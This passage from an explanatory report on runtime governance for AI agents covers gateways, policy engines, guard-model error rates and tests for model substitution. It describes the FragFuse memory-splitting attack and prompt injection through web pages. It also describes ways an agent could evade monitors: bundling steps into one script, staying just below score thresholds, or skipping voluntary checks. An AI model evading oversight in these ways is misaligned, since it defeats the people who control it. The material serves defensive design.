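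The study is too small to show how common silent errors are. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and the repeated runs used a single problem. Ruddell also replaced the Mistral model in those runs with an earlier version not trained to follow instructions. He has not published his detector's formulas, though he offers them on request. He founded a company that sells assessments based on this method. In the abstract, he claims that one set of corrective prompts made a third model worse, but the results show no such case.

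It is also unclear what the test measures. The models gave the wrong answer because the prompt told them to count steps in a strange way. Mistral may have shown no sign of conflict because it was just following those instructions, which a gateway could have read in plain text.

Ruddell's results only partly support his conclusion that silent errors make outside enforcement necessary. Only the party running the model can read a warning in its activations, which favours the provider. When there is no warning, an outside layer can still stop the consequences. A gateway can hold the finished tool call and check the refund amount before any money moves, without having to detect the error as the model generates it. Ruddell recommends outside verification for important actions when a model gives no signal. But this works only for errors that a rule about actions can recognise, and a check on the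 amount would not catch a €40 refund sent to the wrong customer.

### Tools that run on the provider's servers

To hold a tool call for inspection, the gateway must also receive the call before the tool runs. Whether that happens depends on where the tool runs.

Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists where each tool runs. The tools for running commands, editing text, storing memories and controlling a browser run on the customer's side, so a gateway can block a proposed call before it runs.

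Other tools run on Anthropic's side. When Claude uses web search, for instance, Anthropic runs the search and returns the query together with the result, so the gateway can log the search but can't prevent it. If the query named a company that the customer secretly planned to buy, a search service has already received that name.

OpenAI has a similar division. Its web search, file search and code interpreter run on OpenAI's servers, and each use appears as a separate item in the response, according to the documentation of Symfony, a software framework that connects to OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Using tools* also describes hosted environments where a model can run shell commands.

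The most important case is a connection to a third party's system. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model call outside services. OpenAI can connect to an MCP server directly from its Agents API, a service that runs agents for customers, and can supply the password or key from a vault attached to the session. The tool call then travels from OpenAI to the tool's owner without passing through the customer's network. This arrangement fails Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked, and a control at the customer's network exit would also miss the call.

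Customers can regain the ability to check actions before they happen, though they lose some convenient features. Outside the Agents API, OpenAI lets developers require their own approval before a remote tool call runs. The Agents API can also connect from an environment that the customer hosts. More simply, a gateway can read the list of tools in each request and refuse any request that includes a provider-run tool.

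### Model calls and tool calls

Even when every tool runs on the customer's side, a gateway for model calls does not see the whole action. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A shopper writes that a parcel never arrived, and the model proposes a refund. The gateway can see both messages. The agent software then sends the refund to the payment system twice because of a fault. The gateway can detect the second payment only if the software includes it in a later request to the model.

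The gap is wider for coding agents. If a model proposes running a test script, the gateway sees the script's name but not everything the script does. The script could delete files or contact another server without any further call to the model.

A proxy for tool calls sits between the agent and the payment system, so it would see a refund request whether the customer asked for the money or the agent obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden on a web page. But it receives only an order number and an amount, which can be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires the conversation that led to the request.

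Help Net Security reports that Traefik Labs makes the same point in support of its own product, which combines both kinds of proxy. Combining them is sensible, but they can come from different companies as long as all model and tool calls in a conversation carry the same identifier, so that a policy engine can match them. The shop could then allow a refund only if the customer had complained about that order. Without a shared identifier, the policy engine would have to match calls by time, which becomes guesswork once hundreds of agents are running.

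Neither proxy tracks what happens inside the tool after it accepts a call. The tool's owner can see this, but usually knows little about what led to the call.

| | Governance layer | Provider | Tool owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The individual user, if the application passes on the identity | The account, and a user identifier if the customer sends one | The holder of the credential |
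| Prompts and answers | Yes, on routes that pass through it | Yes | No, apart from what the tool call contains |
| Raw reasoning | No; a summary at most | Yes | No |
| Activations | No | Yes, if it records them | No |
| Calls to customer-run tools | The proposal; also the call itself if the layer includes a tool proxy | The proposal, and the result that the agent reports | The call it receives |
| Calls to provider-run tools | What the provider reports, usually afterwards | Yes | The call it receives, apparently from the provider |
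| Effects inside the tool | Only what the tool reports back | Only what reaches the model | Yes |
| Other customers' use of the model | No | Yes | No |
| Other providers' models | Yes, if it routes calls to them | No | No |

The provider and the layer have different advantages in the last two rows. A provider can compare many customers, which helps it notice one attacker working through several accounts. A gateway can compare models from several providers, for example by sending the same question to two of them and asking a person to review the case if their answers differ. It can also show that one provider's model refuses a type of legitimate request that the others accept.

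### Testing whether the model has changed

A customer who asks for a particular model has to trust that the provider is supplying it, because the provider writes the model name in the response. A router's operator has an obvious motive to substitute a cheaper model, and even an honest provider may change a model's behaviour without announcing it.

An outside party can look for such changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers. Because a model usually gives slightly different answers to the same question, the tester has to check whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other.

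Let $X$ be a set of answers to a prompt collected in January, and $Y$ a set of answers to the same prompt collected in June. The tester picks a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the share of positions at which they have the same word. Let $\bar{k}(X,X)$ be the average similarity between different January answers, $\bar{k}(Y,Y)$ the same for June, and $\bar{k}(X,Y)$ the average similarity between a January answer and a June one. Then

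$$D = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y).$$

If nothing has changed, a January answer resembles a June answer as closely as it resembles another January answer, so $D$ is near zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets, and recalculates $D$. After a thousand such splits, the tester knows how large $D$ tends to be when the dates make no difference. If the real value is larger than 99% of the values from the random splits, something has probably changed. With several prompts, the tester adds up the values of $D$ and shuffles answers only within each prompt.

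A simpler test uses questions with known answers and compares the scores between periods. Smaller changes require many more questions to detect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, a tester needs about 60 answers in each period to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, and about 680 to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. A company that runs the test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat a test before accusing anyone.

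Neither version would easily detect a change confined to a rare type of request, such as the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5. Those limits would most likely have affected none of the requests in a random sample of 680 ordinary requests.

The tester also needs something to compare with. For an open-weight model, the tester can run the published version and compare its answers with a router's. For a closed model bought through a router, the tester can buy the same model directly from its developer. If the developer is under suspicion, the only reference is the model's past behaviour, so the customer must have collected answers before the change. A gateway can store those answers from the start. It can also send the questions to a second provider to rule out some other explanations. If scores fall at both providers at once, the fault is probably in the customer's prompts or marking.

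Providers have recently made testing somewhat harder. Testers used to reduce the variation between answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Anthropic now rejects any value but the default on its newer models, and the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that includes the setting. Tests therefore need more samples, which makes them cost more.

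A provider or router could also recognise test questions that arrive every Monday and treat them differently. A gateway can make this harder by mixing the tests into the company's real requests, which it already sends with the same key. Even then, a positive result shows only that the answers have changed. The cause could be a different model, a new safety classifier or a change to hidden instructions.

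Proof of which model ran would have to come from the provider's side. One method runs the model in protected hardware that issues a signed statement of the software inside it. Ansari found that Google sells such hardware for general computing but does not use it for calls to its own models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document nothing equivalent. He estimates that this method will be ready in about two to three years, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Another method attaches a mathematical proof to each answer, but generating one for a large model is still far too slow and expensive, and he expects the method to be ready in five to ten years. A signed statement would also have to cover the prompts and internal adjustments applied to the model, since the Fable limits could have changed the model's answers without replacing the model.

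## How a rule becomes a decision to allow, change or block

Most rules do not depend on which model wrote an answer. A €500 refund limit, for example, applies to the tool call, whichever model proposed it. A manager first writes the limit as a sentence, and the layer has to turn that sentence into a decision about a particular refund while the agent waits.

### From interception to log

Suppose the online shop's agent proposes a refund of €620. A typical layer handles the call in six steps:

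1. **Intercept.** The enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the payment system.
2. **Identify the caller.** The credential attached to the call shows which agent sent it and on whose behalf.
3. **Gather context.** The policy engine looks up facts that the call leaves out, such as the price of the order and whether a manager has already approved the refund.
4. **Evaluate.** The engine compares the call with the rules and finds that €620 exceeds the limit.
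5. **Act.** The enforcement point carries out the engine's decision, which here is to hold the refund for a manager.
6. **Log.** The layer records the call, the rule and the decision.

Some checks need to happen only once per task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an engine that checks an agent before it starts a task. The engine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the agent's definition and compares it with the one recorded when the company registered the agent. If someone has changed the agent's prompts or tools since then, the task does not start. During the task, the engine keeps a running summary of facts such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history before each step. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. At least two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, which is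 building a product of this kind.

Evaluation gets harder when rules conflict. In Baracaldo's example, one rule forbids an agent to send email and another requires it to message an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. Older access-control systems often settle such conflicts by a fixed order. If a prohibition always takes precedence, for instance, the agent can't send the emergency message. Hospitals have long made exceptions for similar cases, letting an emergency doctor open a patient's chart without the usual permission. She finds that most current tools for AI applications instead apply the rule whose wording is closest to the request, so the outcome depends partly on how someone phrased the request.

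The log has to contain enough for an auditor to repeat the decision. Kaptein and colleagues would store the proposed step, the context the engine used, the engine's score and decision, and the version of the rules in force. Baracaldo also wants standard codes for refusals, like the "404" that a web server returns for a missing page. Clear codes could help auditors and also prevent accidents, because an agent that mistakes a refusal for a fault might respond dangerously. When Jha and colleagues, whom Baracaldo cites, exposed agents to harmless errors such as a missing file, 64.7% of the affected runs led to dangerous actions, including attempts to get around access controls.

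### Six possible actions

A layer can do more than let a call through or stop it.

| Action | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | A question about opening hours goes through unchanged | Harm that no rule covers also goes through |
| Redact | The gateway replaces a card number with a placeholder | The model may need the missing text |
| Rewrite | A second model removes a dosage recommendation from an answer | The new text may contain new errors |
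| Send to another model | A prompt with patient data goes to a model on the company's own machines | The other model may answer less well |
| Hold for a person | A manager reviews a €620 refund | The customer waits, and the manager may approve without reading |
| Block | The refund does not go out | A legitimate task may fail |

Some interfaces offer fewer choices; Microsoft's, for example, lets an outside check only approve or block.

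Rewriting is the most complicated of the six. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a judge first checks whether an answer is safe. If it isn't, the system picks out the written policies that the answer most likely breaks and gives them to a rewriting model. The same judge then checks the new version. This repeats up to a set number of times, and if the last version still fails, the user gets a refusal.

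Because the same judge evaluates answers and selects the examples that train the rewriter, the rewriter may learn to produce text that passes the judge without fully complying with the policy. The judge also bases its verdict on a summary of the scores for all policies, so adding a policy can change the verdict on an unrelated answer. A company using such a system would have to retest its old rules whenever it added a new one. It should also tell users when it has rewritten an answer, or it would repeat Anthropic's mistake with the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5.

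Kaptein and colleagues point out that if calls are held for human approval, a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can properly review. The rules therefore have to hold only selected calls. An attacker can also lead an agent to the point of approval through a series of steps that each look harmless, so the reviewer needs to see the relevant earlier steps.

### Why streamed answers are hard to block

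Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as the model produces it. If a gateway passes on every piece immediately, the user may have read half of a harmful answer before the gateway has enough text to recognise it as harmful. The gateway can cut off the rest and the application can clear the screen, but neither can take back what the user has already read or copied.

The gateway could hold the whole answer until it has checked it, but the user would see nothing in the meantime. Some exact rules require holding back only a little text. A card number has at most 19 digits, so a gateway that always holds back the last few dozen characters can catch a number that arrives in two pieces. A rule against dangerous instructions has no such limit, because the harm may emerge only over several paragraphs.

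Researchers have tried to make guard models better at judging unfinished text. An ordinary guard model would have to reread the answer from the beginning each time a new piece arrived, which is wasteful. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor that runs alongside the model and can stop it partway through an answer. Its developers trained it on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with labels on individual tokens, so it could learn where in an answer the harm begins.

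*Predict, Don't React* (2026) goes further and tries to intervene before the harm appears. Its monitor, StreamGuard, estimates from the text so far how harmful the likely continuations are. On a test of streamed answers, StreamGuard intervened in time more often, and missed fewer unsafe answers, than a comparable monitor trained to find the point where harm begins. It needs only the text, so a gateway could run it without the provider's help. But it can also stop an answer that would have turned out fine, such as one that explains how a poison works before explaining the antidote.

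Tool calls are easier to stop than text. Even if a model streams a tool call, the agent software can't run it until the last argument arrives, so the gateway has time to check it.

### Exact rules and rules that need judgement

Baracaldo classifies policies on two scales. The strict-to-fuzzy scale describes how precisely the rule is defined, and the hard-to-soft scale describes how firmly the mechanism enforces it. Hard enforcement is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same result. Soft enforcement relies on a model and can fail unpredictably.

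She recommends hard enforcement wherever the rule is precise enough to allow it. A program can compare a message with a list of forbidden words, or find a US Social Security number by its pattern of digits. A rule such as "prevent hateful speech" can't be checked this way, so it needs a guard model. Many applications need both methods.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, is an extreme case because researchers still disagree about how to define it. Baracaldo considers soft enforcement the best available option, and her main example is steering the model's internal activations. A gateway in front of a commercial model cannot access those activations, so it would have to add an instruction to the prompt or use a guard model to check answers for sycophancy.

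Code can apply a precise rule correctly and still not do what the rule's author wanted. A ban on the word "kill" blocks a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, and lets through a threat that uses another verb. Baracaldo's example of a concrete rule, removing social security numbers and names, is exact only for the numbers, which have a fixed format. Names don't, and some, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words. She suggests adding approximate matching to catch what the exact pattern misses.

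Developers can sometimes turn a written policy into exact code. Oliver Goodenough, for example, described a system in which a language model translates the terms of a health insurance policy into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A lawyer could check that translation once, before any customer depends on it. But a language model also has to extract the facts from each new claim, and even a correct rule can give the wrong answer if the model misreads the date of an operation.

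Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic, because otherwise an auditor could not reproduce a decision from the log. They fit guard models into this scheme by treating each use of one as another step in the agent's history. An exact rule can then require the engine to block the answer if the guard model returned "unsafe". An auditor can later see why the engine blocked the answer, but the guard model's verdict may still have been wrong.

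### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind the model

Writing a rule into the system prompt is the easiest way to apply it, and this can be done with any rule that can be put into words. However, it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one long sequence of tokens, and calculates from it how likely each possible next token is. An instruction never to delete files makes a deletion command less likely, but no later step checks the command against the instruction and stops it.

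Anyone who can add text to the sequence can change the probabilities. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, but McCauley and colleagues found that current models don't do so reliably when the two conflict, according to a benchmark that Baracaldo cites. Baracaldo also describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless entries in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts.

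FragFuse also defeated three separate guard systems that relied on language models. Moving a check out of the main model therefore isn't enough if another model performs it by reading text that the attacker controls. An access rule on the database would still work, because it checks only the credential.

Prompted rules can still reduce violations. Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan (2026) make the boldest claim for them in *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)*. Their system, which they also call Dynamic Behavioral Constraints, puts 150 written controls into the system prompt. To test it, they had an attacking model hold five-turn conversations with the target models, using tricks such as role play and false claims of authority. The attacking model turned its best attempts into 260 standalone prompts covering 30 kinds of risk. Three other models then judged the answers by majority vote.

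| System prompt | Share of answers judged risky |
|---|---|
| None | 7.19% |
| A generic instruction to "be safe, factual, polite" | 7.15% |
| All 150 controls | 4.55% |
| All 150 controls, after an instruction to override them | 4.83% |

The paper reports the fall from 7.19% to 4.55% as a 36.8% reduction in risk. The absolute reduction is 2.64 percentage points, or about seven answers if a model answers each of the 260 prompts once. The paper states that it will give confidence intervals for all such rates but includes none for these totals, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

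The comparison also favours the system because the alternative was only a one-line instruction to be polite. A carefully written page of instructions might have done as well as the 150 controls. No person checked the judges' verdicts. Mohan and colleagues concede that the judges may favour answers written in the style the controls encourage, and that results got worse for some risks, including the handling of typing errors. The override test used a prepared instruction, whereas a determined attacker would keep trying new ones. Mohan also has an interest in the result, since he founded the company Yonih Ventures and the system carries his name.

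Even by the paper's own figures, about one attack in 22 succeeded with all the controls in place. That failure rate may be acceptable for rules about tone or style, but not for a rule against deleting a database. A gateway can usefully add the same guidance to every request, as long as something else checks the actions that matter.

### Decisions that depend on earlier steps

An ordinary access rule considers one action at a time. It can let an agent read files, or stop it from sending email, but it cannot allow both while forbidding the agent to email what it has just read. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations companies fear are sequences of this kind. They write a policy as a function:

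$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including the company's record of its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the path, the list of steps the agent has completed so far. $s^*$ is the step it now proposes, and $\Sigma$ is information shared across all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate policy $j$.

An access rule is a simple case of the function that uses only the agent and the type of step. It returns 0 if the agent has permission and 1 if not, regardless of what happened before. A rule given in the prompt doesn't fit the function, because it changes which steps the agent is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate them.

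Suppose a manufacturer's agent handles correspondence with suppliers and can read the company's files and send email. The company labels each file with a sensitivity from 0 to 4. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies gives each step the agent takes a score. If a step sends data outside the company, its score is the highest sensitivity the agent has read so far, divided by 4. Any other step scores 0. The company chooses to allow steps that score below 0.5, block those that score 1, and hold the rest for a person to review.

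| Step | What the agent proposes | Permission check | Highest sensitivity read before this step | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public price list (level 0) | Allowed | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | Email the price list to a supplier | Allowed | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | Read a confidential merger plan (level 3) | Allowed | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 4 | Email a summary to the supplier | Allowed | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Hold |

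Steps 2 and 4 are the same type of action with the same recipient, and the permission check treats them the same way. The path-based policy holds step 4 because of what the agent read at step 3. A filter that checked only the email might miss the problem, since a summary can reveal a merger without containing any marked phrase.

The policy can also hold messages that are harmless. If the agent had only asked the supplier to confirm a delivery date at step 4, the score would still have been 0.75, because the score depends on what the agent has read, not on what it is sending. The company could reduce these false alarms by giving confidential work to a separate agent that never contacts suppliers.

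That separation works only if the agents cannot pass information to each other unnoticed. Suppose the agent that read the merger plan gives a summary to a second agent. The second agent's own path contains no confidential reads, so the engine can stop its email only if the shared record $\Sigma$ carries the sensitivity over from the first agent. Kyvvu's engine updates this record with a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues admit that the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once.

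Rules about human approval need careful wording too. Another sample policy allows a high-risk agent to take an external action if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in its path. Read literally, this policy would let the agent send the merger summary at step 4 because a manager had approved the price list at step 2. A safer policy would tie each approval to one recipient and one exact text.

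The engine normally has many policies to combine. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that a step violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \left(1 - \pi_j\right)$$

If ten policies each return 0.1, the combined score is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. In this example, that is enough to hold a step even though no single policy gave it a high score. The paper warns about this effect and suggests first running new policies for a while in a mode that only records what they would have done. The formula also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Two policies that test for the same leak would count it twice, so two scores of 0.5 would combine to 0.75 when the true probability might still be 0.5.

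The scores are also not real probabilities yet. To calibrate them, a company would need many recorded tasks in which people had marked the actual violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say there is not enough of this data. Kyvvu treats its scores as measures of severity instead.

The paper also proposes that a company should get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a fixed limit. It counts violations using only the score at the last step of each task. If a manager mistakenly released the merger summary and the agent then saved a note to its own files, the note would score 0 under the leak policy, and the total would leave out the earlier violation. Using the highest score from any step in the task would avoid this.

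The agent's own behaviour can create two further gaps. It can put both the reading and the emailing into one script, which the engine would treat as a single step. Preventing this requires an isolated environment that reports each file access and connection separately. An agent could also learn to keep every step just below the threshold. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called it reasonable but fragile to assume that current agents do not plan ways around the layer. That assumption looks more fragile after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

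### When the check does not answer

A policy engine can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. The enforcement point then either lets the waiting call through unchecked (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where the law requires a guarantee. Because a fault in the engine can then stop every agent in the company, they also recommend backup engines and constant monitoring. Attackers can exploit either setting. Someone could overload a guard model with long prompts to slip a forbidden request through a layer that fails open, or to shut down the service if the layer fails closed.

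A company might reasonably choose whether to fail open or closed by type of action, for example by letting staff continue to draft text during an outage while stopping all payments. This is riskier with path-based policies, because later decisions depend on a record of earlier steps. Suppose the engine is down at step 3 of the example and the layer fails open because reading a file seems harmless. If nothing records that the agent has read the merger plan, the email at step 4 will score 0 even if the engine is working again by then. After any gap in the record, the engine should treat the task as though the agent had read the most sensitive data available to it.

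Some layers examine an agent's logs only after it has acted. They can raise an alarm but cannot block the action, so it always goes ahead, as it would if a layer failed open. Kaptein and colleagues regard this approach as a fallback for companies that use another firm's agents and receive logs but cannot intervene.

The paper also distinguishes enforced checks from voluntary ones, in which the agent calls the engine and could skip the call. It says agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step, but it does not establish whether the surrounding software makes that call unavoidable, so it is unclear whether the check is enforced. A skipped call is worse than a crashed engine because the enforcement point has nothing to hold and no failure to report.

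### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Many of the parts such a layer needs are already on sale. Ansari compared four vendors to rate twenty mechanisms for governing a model in use. That comparison also supplied much of the earlier evidence on what providers offer. Six of the mechanisms monitor what a system does, seven verify that the evidence is genuine, and seven enforce limits. The twenty include output filters, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions and sandboxes.

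He rates each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs about two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | No production version exists | 1 |

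Where sources disagree, he takes the more cautious rating. Even so, "currently deployable" means only that the basic technology is in use, often for billing or preventing abuse, not that a regulator could rely on it. One of the fifteen, the reporting of capability tests, depends on the developer's honesty.

Ansari therefore asks separately whom each mechanism would stop. He considers four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains the model) at three levels of resources, the highest being a state. This table gives the number of mechanisms, out of twenty, that he rates adequate against users and deployers:

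| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

None of the twenty mechanisms fully protects against a state-level deployer. Three offer partial protection: protected hardware that attests to what it runs, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits. The other seventeen are inadequate. The main reason is that a state can run a model on its own machines, beyond the reach of a provider's filters, meters and quotas, so better filters would not change this result.

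Ansari's ratings understate how well enforcement outside the model works against people who retrain it. Retraining can remove a model's safety behaviour, and he rates output filtering inadequate against anyone with at least medium resources who retrains a model. But he scores each mechanism as a whole, including the parts inside the model. He notes that separate classifiers, external sandboxes and account suspensions still work after retraining, unless the person who retrained the model also controls the platform.

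Ansari's ratings had fairly little independent checking. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and was one level more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven mechanisms, a single changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody else rated the mechanisms against the different adversaries, so the table of users and deployers is Ansari's judgement alone. He searched the vendors' documentation by keyword without reading it all, and his evidence on Amazon comes from a single user guide of about 4,800 pages.

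## Errors, delay and running cost

Ansari's ratings cover which mechanisms exist and whom they might stop, but not how often a mechanism makes the wrong decision, how long it takes or what it costs to run. Those numbers often determine whether a company leaves its governance layer on.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

A check's miss rate is the share of rule-breaking calls that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags. Anyone reviewing the flags also needs to know the check's precision, the share of flagged calls that broke a rule.

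Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose a company sends 1,000,000 calls through its gateway and 1,000 of them break a rule. Its guard model catches 90% of the violations, so it blocks 900 and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 calls, which adds 9,990 false blocks. The precision is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.3\%.$$

About eleven of every twelve blocks stop a harmless call. Catching every violation would raise precision, the share of blocks that are correct, to only 9.1%. To reach 50%, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.09%.

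Test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic, so a guard can score well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) had five language models judge whether each of 1,081 tool calls fitted the agent's task, first in Chinese and then in English translation. On the Chinese set, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.0% of the calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned documents, and flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones. If half of all calls were attacks, its precision (the share of flagged calls that are attacks) would be 96.7%. At a more realistic attack rate of 1%, its precision would be 22.7%, the best result for any single judge in the study. In English, GPT-4o-mini flagged 12.3% of harmless calls, and its precision at the 1% rate fell to 7.3%.

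At the same prevalence, the imaginary guard above would have a higher precision, 48%, because it flags only 1% of harmless calls. If only one call in a thousand were an attack, GPT-4o-mini's precision would fall from 22.7% to about 2.8%.

Ge calculated the precision figures with a formula rather than measuring them from alarms in a working system. GPT-4o-mini both generated and judged the test calls, which may have made them easier for it to judge, and Ge checked the labels on a tenth of them without a second reviewer. The original attacks were not adapted to the judge, and when Ge wrote 30 new ones designed to evade detection, GPT-4o-mini caught only half.

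Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a long task. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 40 harmless calls has a 33% chance ($1 - 0.99^{40}$) of being wrongly blocked at least once. At a 3.2% false-positive rate, the chance is 73%.

### How guard models compare

A company can make a guard stricter so that it misses fewer attacks, but the guard will then block more legitimate work. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measures this trade-off for a guard that grades each proposed call by severity. When the guard blocked only calls at level 4, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and it wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless tasks. The developers rescored the same grades as if the guard had blocked every call from level 2 upwards. Under that rule, 3.2% of attacks would have succeeded, but the guard would have wrongly blocked 14.6% of harmless tasks.

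Existing guard models differ widely in how they balance false positives against misses. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them on prompts, written reasoning and final answers. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had much higher false-positive rates than miss rates, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and several others had the opposite problem. Only a few were reasonably balanced. Llama Guard 3 also erred towards misses, so a customer who upgraded from Llama Guard 2 could have gone from many false positives to many misses without changing any rules.

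*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares guards by setting each one to flag at most about 10% of harmless cases and then counting the harmful cases it catches. Llama Guard 4 caught 83–89% of harmful tasks that a user had split into smaller requests, depending on which list of policies it received, and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Llama Guard 4 caught about half of the attacks and Qwen3Guard about a quarter. Most companies could not tolerate the false-alarm rate allowed in these tests, since a 10% rate would produce 99,900 false blocks in the million-call example.

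False-positive rates of this size are common in published tests. *Exstill* (2026) reports a comparison of guards on 72,229 test items in six languages, run by the developer of one of them. On one measure, the developer's 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models. It recognised harmful content almost as well as the best of those models. Test sets often include harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, so guards may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. A company can measure its own rate only by running the guard on its own calls.

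False alarms also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that act in a physical environment, such as household robots. In one set of tests, the agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks with no guard. When Llama Guard checked what the agent perceived, the false-positive rate was 2.7% and the agent completed 59.2%. When EMBGuard checked the agent's plans, the false-positive rate was 26.8% and the agent completed 45.2%.

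### What a second check adds

Companies often put two checks in place so that one can catch what the other misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same calls. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two miss rates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both checks miss the same violation:

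$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two checks each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, they miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$. The second check still catches 45% of the violations that the first misses, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%.

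The formula applies only when both checks receive the same input, which they don't if the first one masks a name or rewrites a sentence. It also can't predict what happens when an attacker designs an input to get past both.

A second check also raises or lowers the number of false alarms, depending on how the company combines the verdicts. The table adds a second guard to the million-call example, with the same error rates as the first, and uses the same correlation between the two guards for misses and for false alarms.

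| Arrangement | Correlation | Missed violations | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | – | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Either guard can block | 0 | 10 | 19,880 | 4.7% |
| Either guard can block | 0.5 | 55 | 14,935 | 6.0% |
| Both guards must agree to block | 0 | 190 | 100 | 89.0% |
| Both guards must agree to block | 0.5 | 145 | 5,045 | 14.5% |

Requiring agreement between checks can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent, but most of that benefit disappears when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

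Ge tested an arrangement of this kind, in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed only the calls that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had flagged for blocking. On the Chinese set, Qwen alone flagged 34.1% of harmless calls, GPT-4o-mini alone flagged 3.2%, and the two together flagged 1.9%. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 1.1%. Precision, assuming 1% of calls are attacks, was 32.8% for the pair and 22.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. The pair caught slightly fewer attacks, 91.9% against 93.0% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

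### How often models make the same mistakes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the errors of two Claude models overlapped when they judged 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked, and each model missed 10.5% of those. If their errors had been independent, both models would have missed 1.1% of the 560, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

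Combining a judge with exact rules worked much better. Yang's 174 rules, which search an action's text for fixed patterns, missed 13.4% of the violations by themselves. Together with one of the Claude judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the rules and the judge missed violations independently. Judges from another vendor did not help nearly as much. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the Claude and OpenAI judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another.

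Yang also found that improving one check does not necessarily improve the whole system. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The evidence for rules has important limits. Yang developed the rule engine and had tuned or patched the rules on most of the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 violations from a domain they did not cover. On another team's set of risky commands, the rules' and judges' errors overlapped considerably more than in the main test. Yang says the study did not prove that the errors were independent. It also did not test the rules against an attacker who had studied them, and someone who knows the forbidden patterns can write a command that matches none of them.

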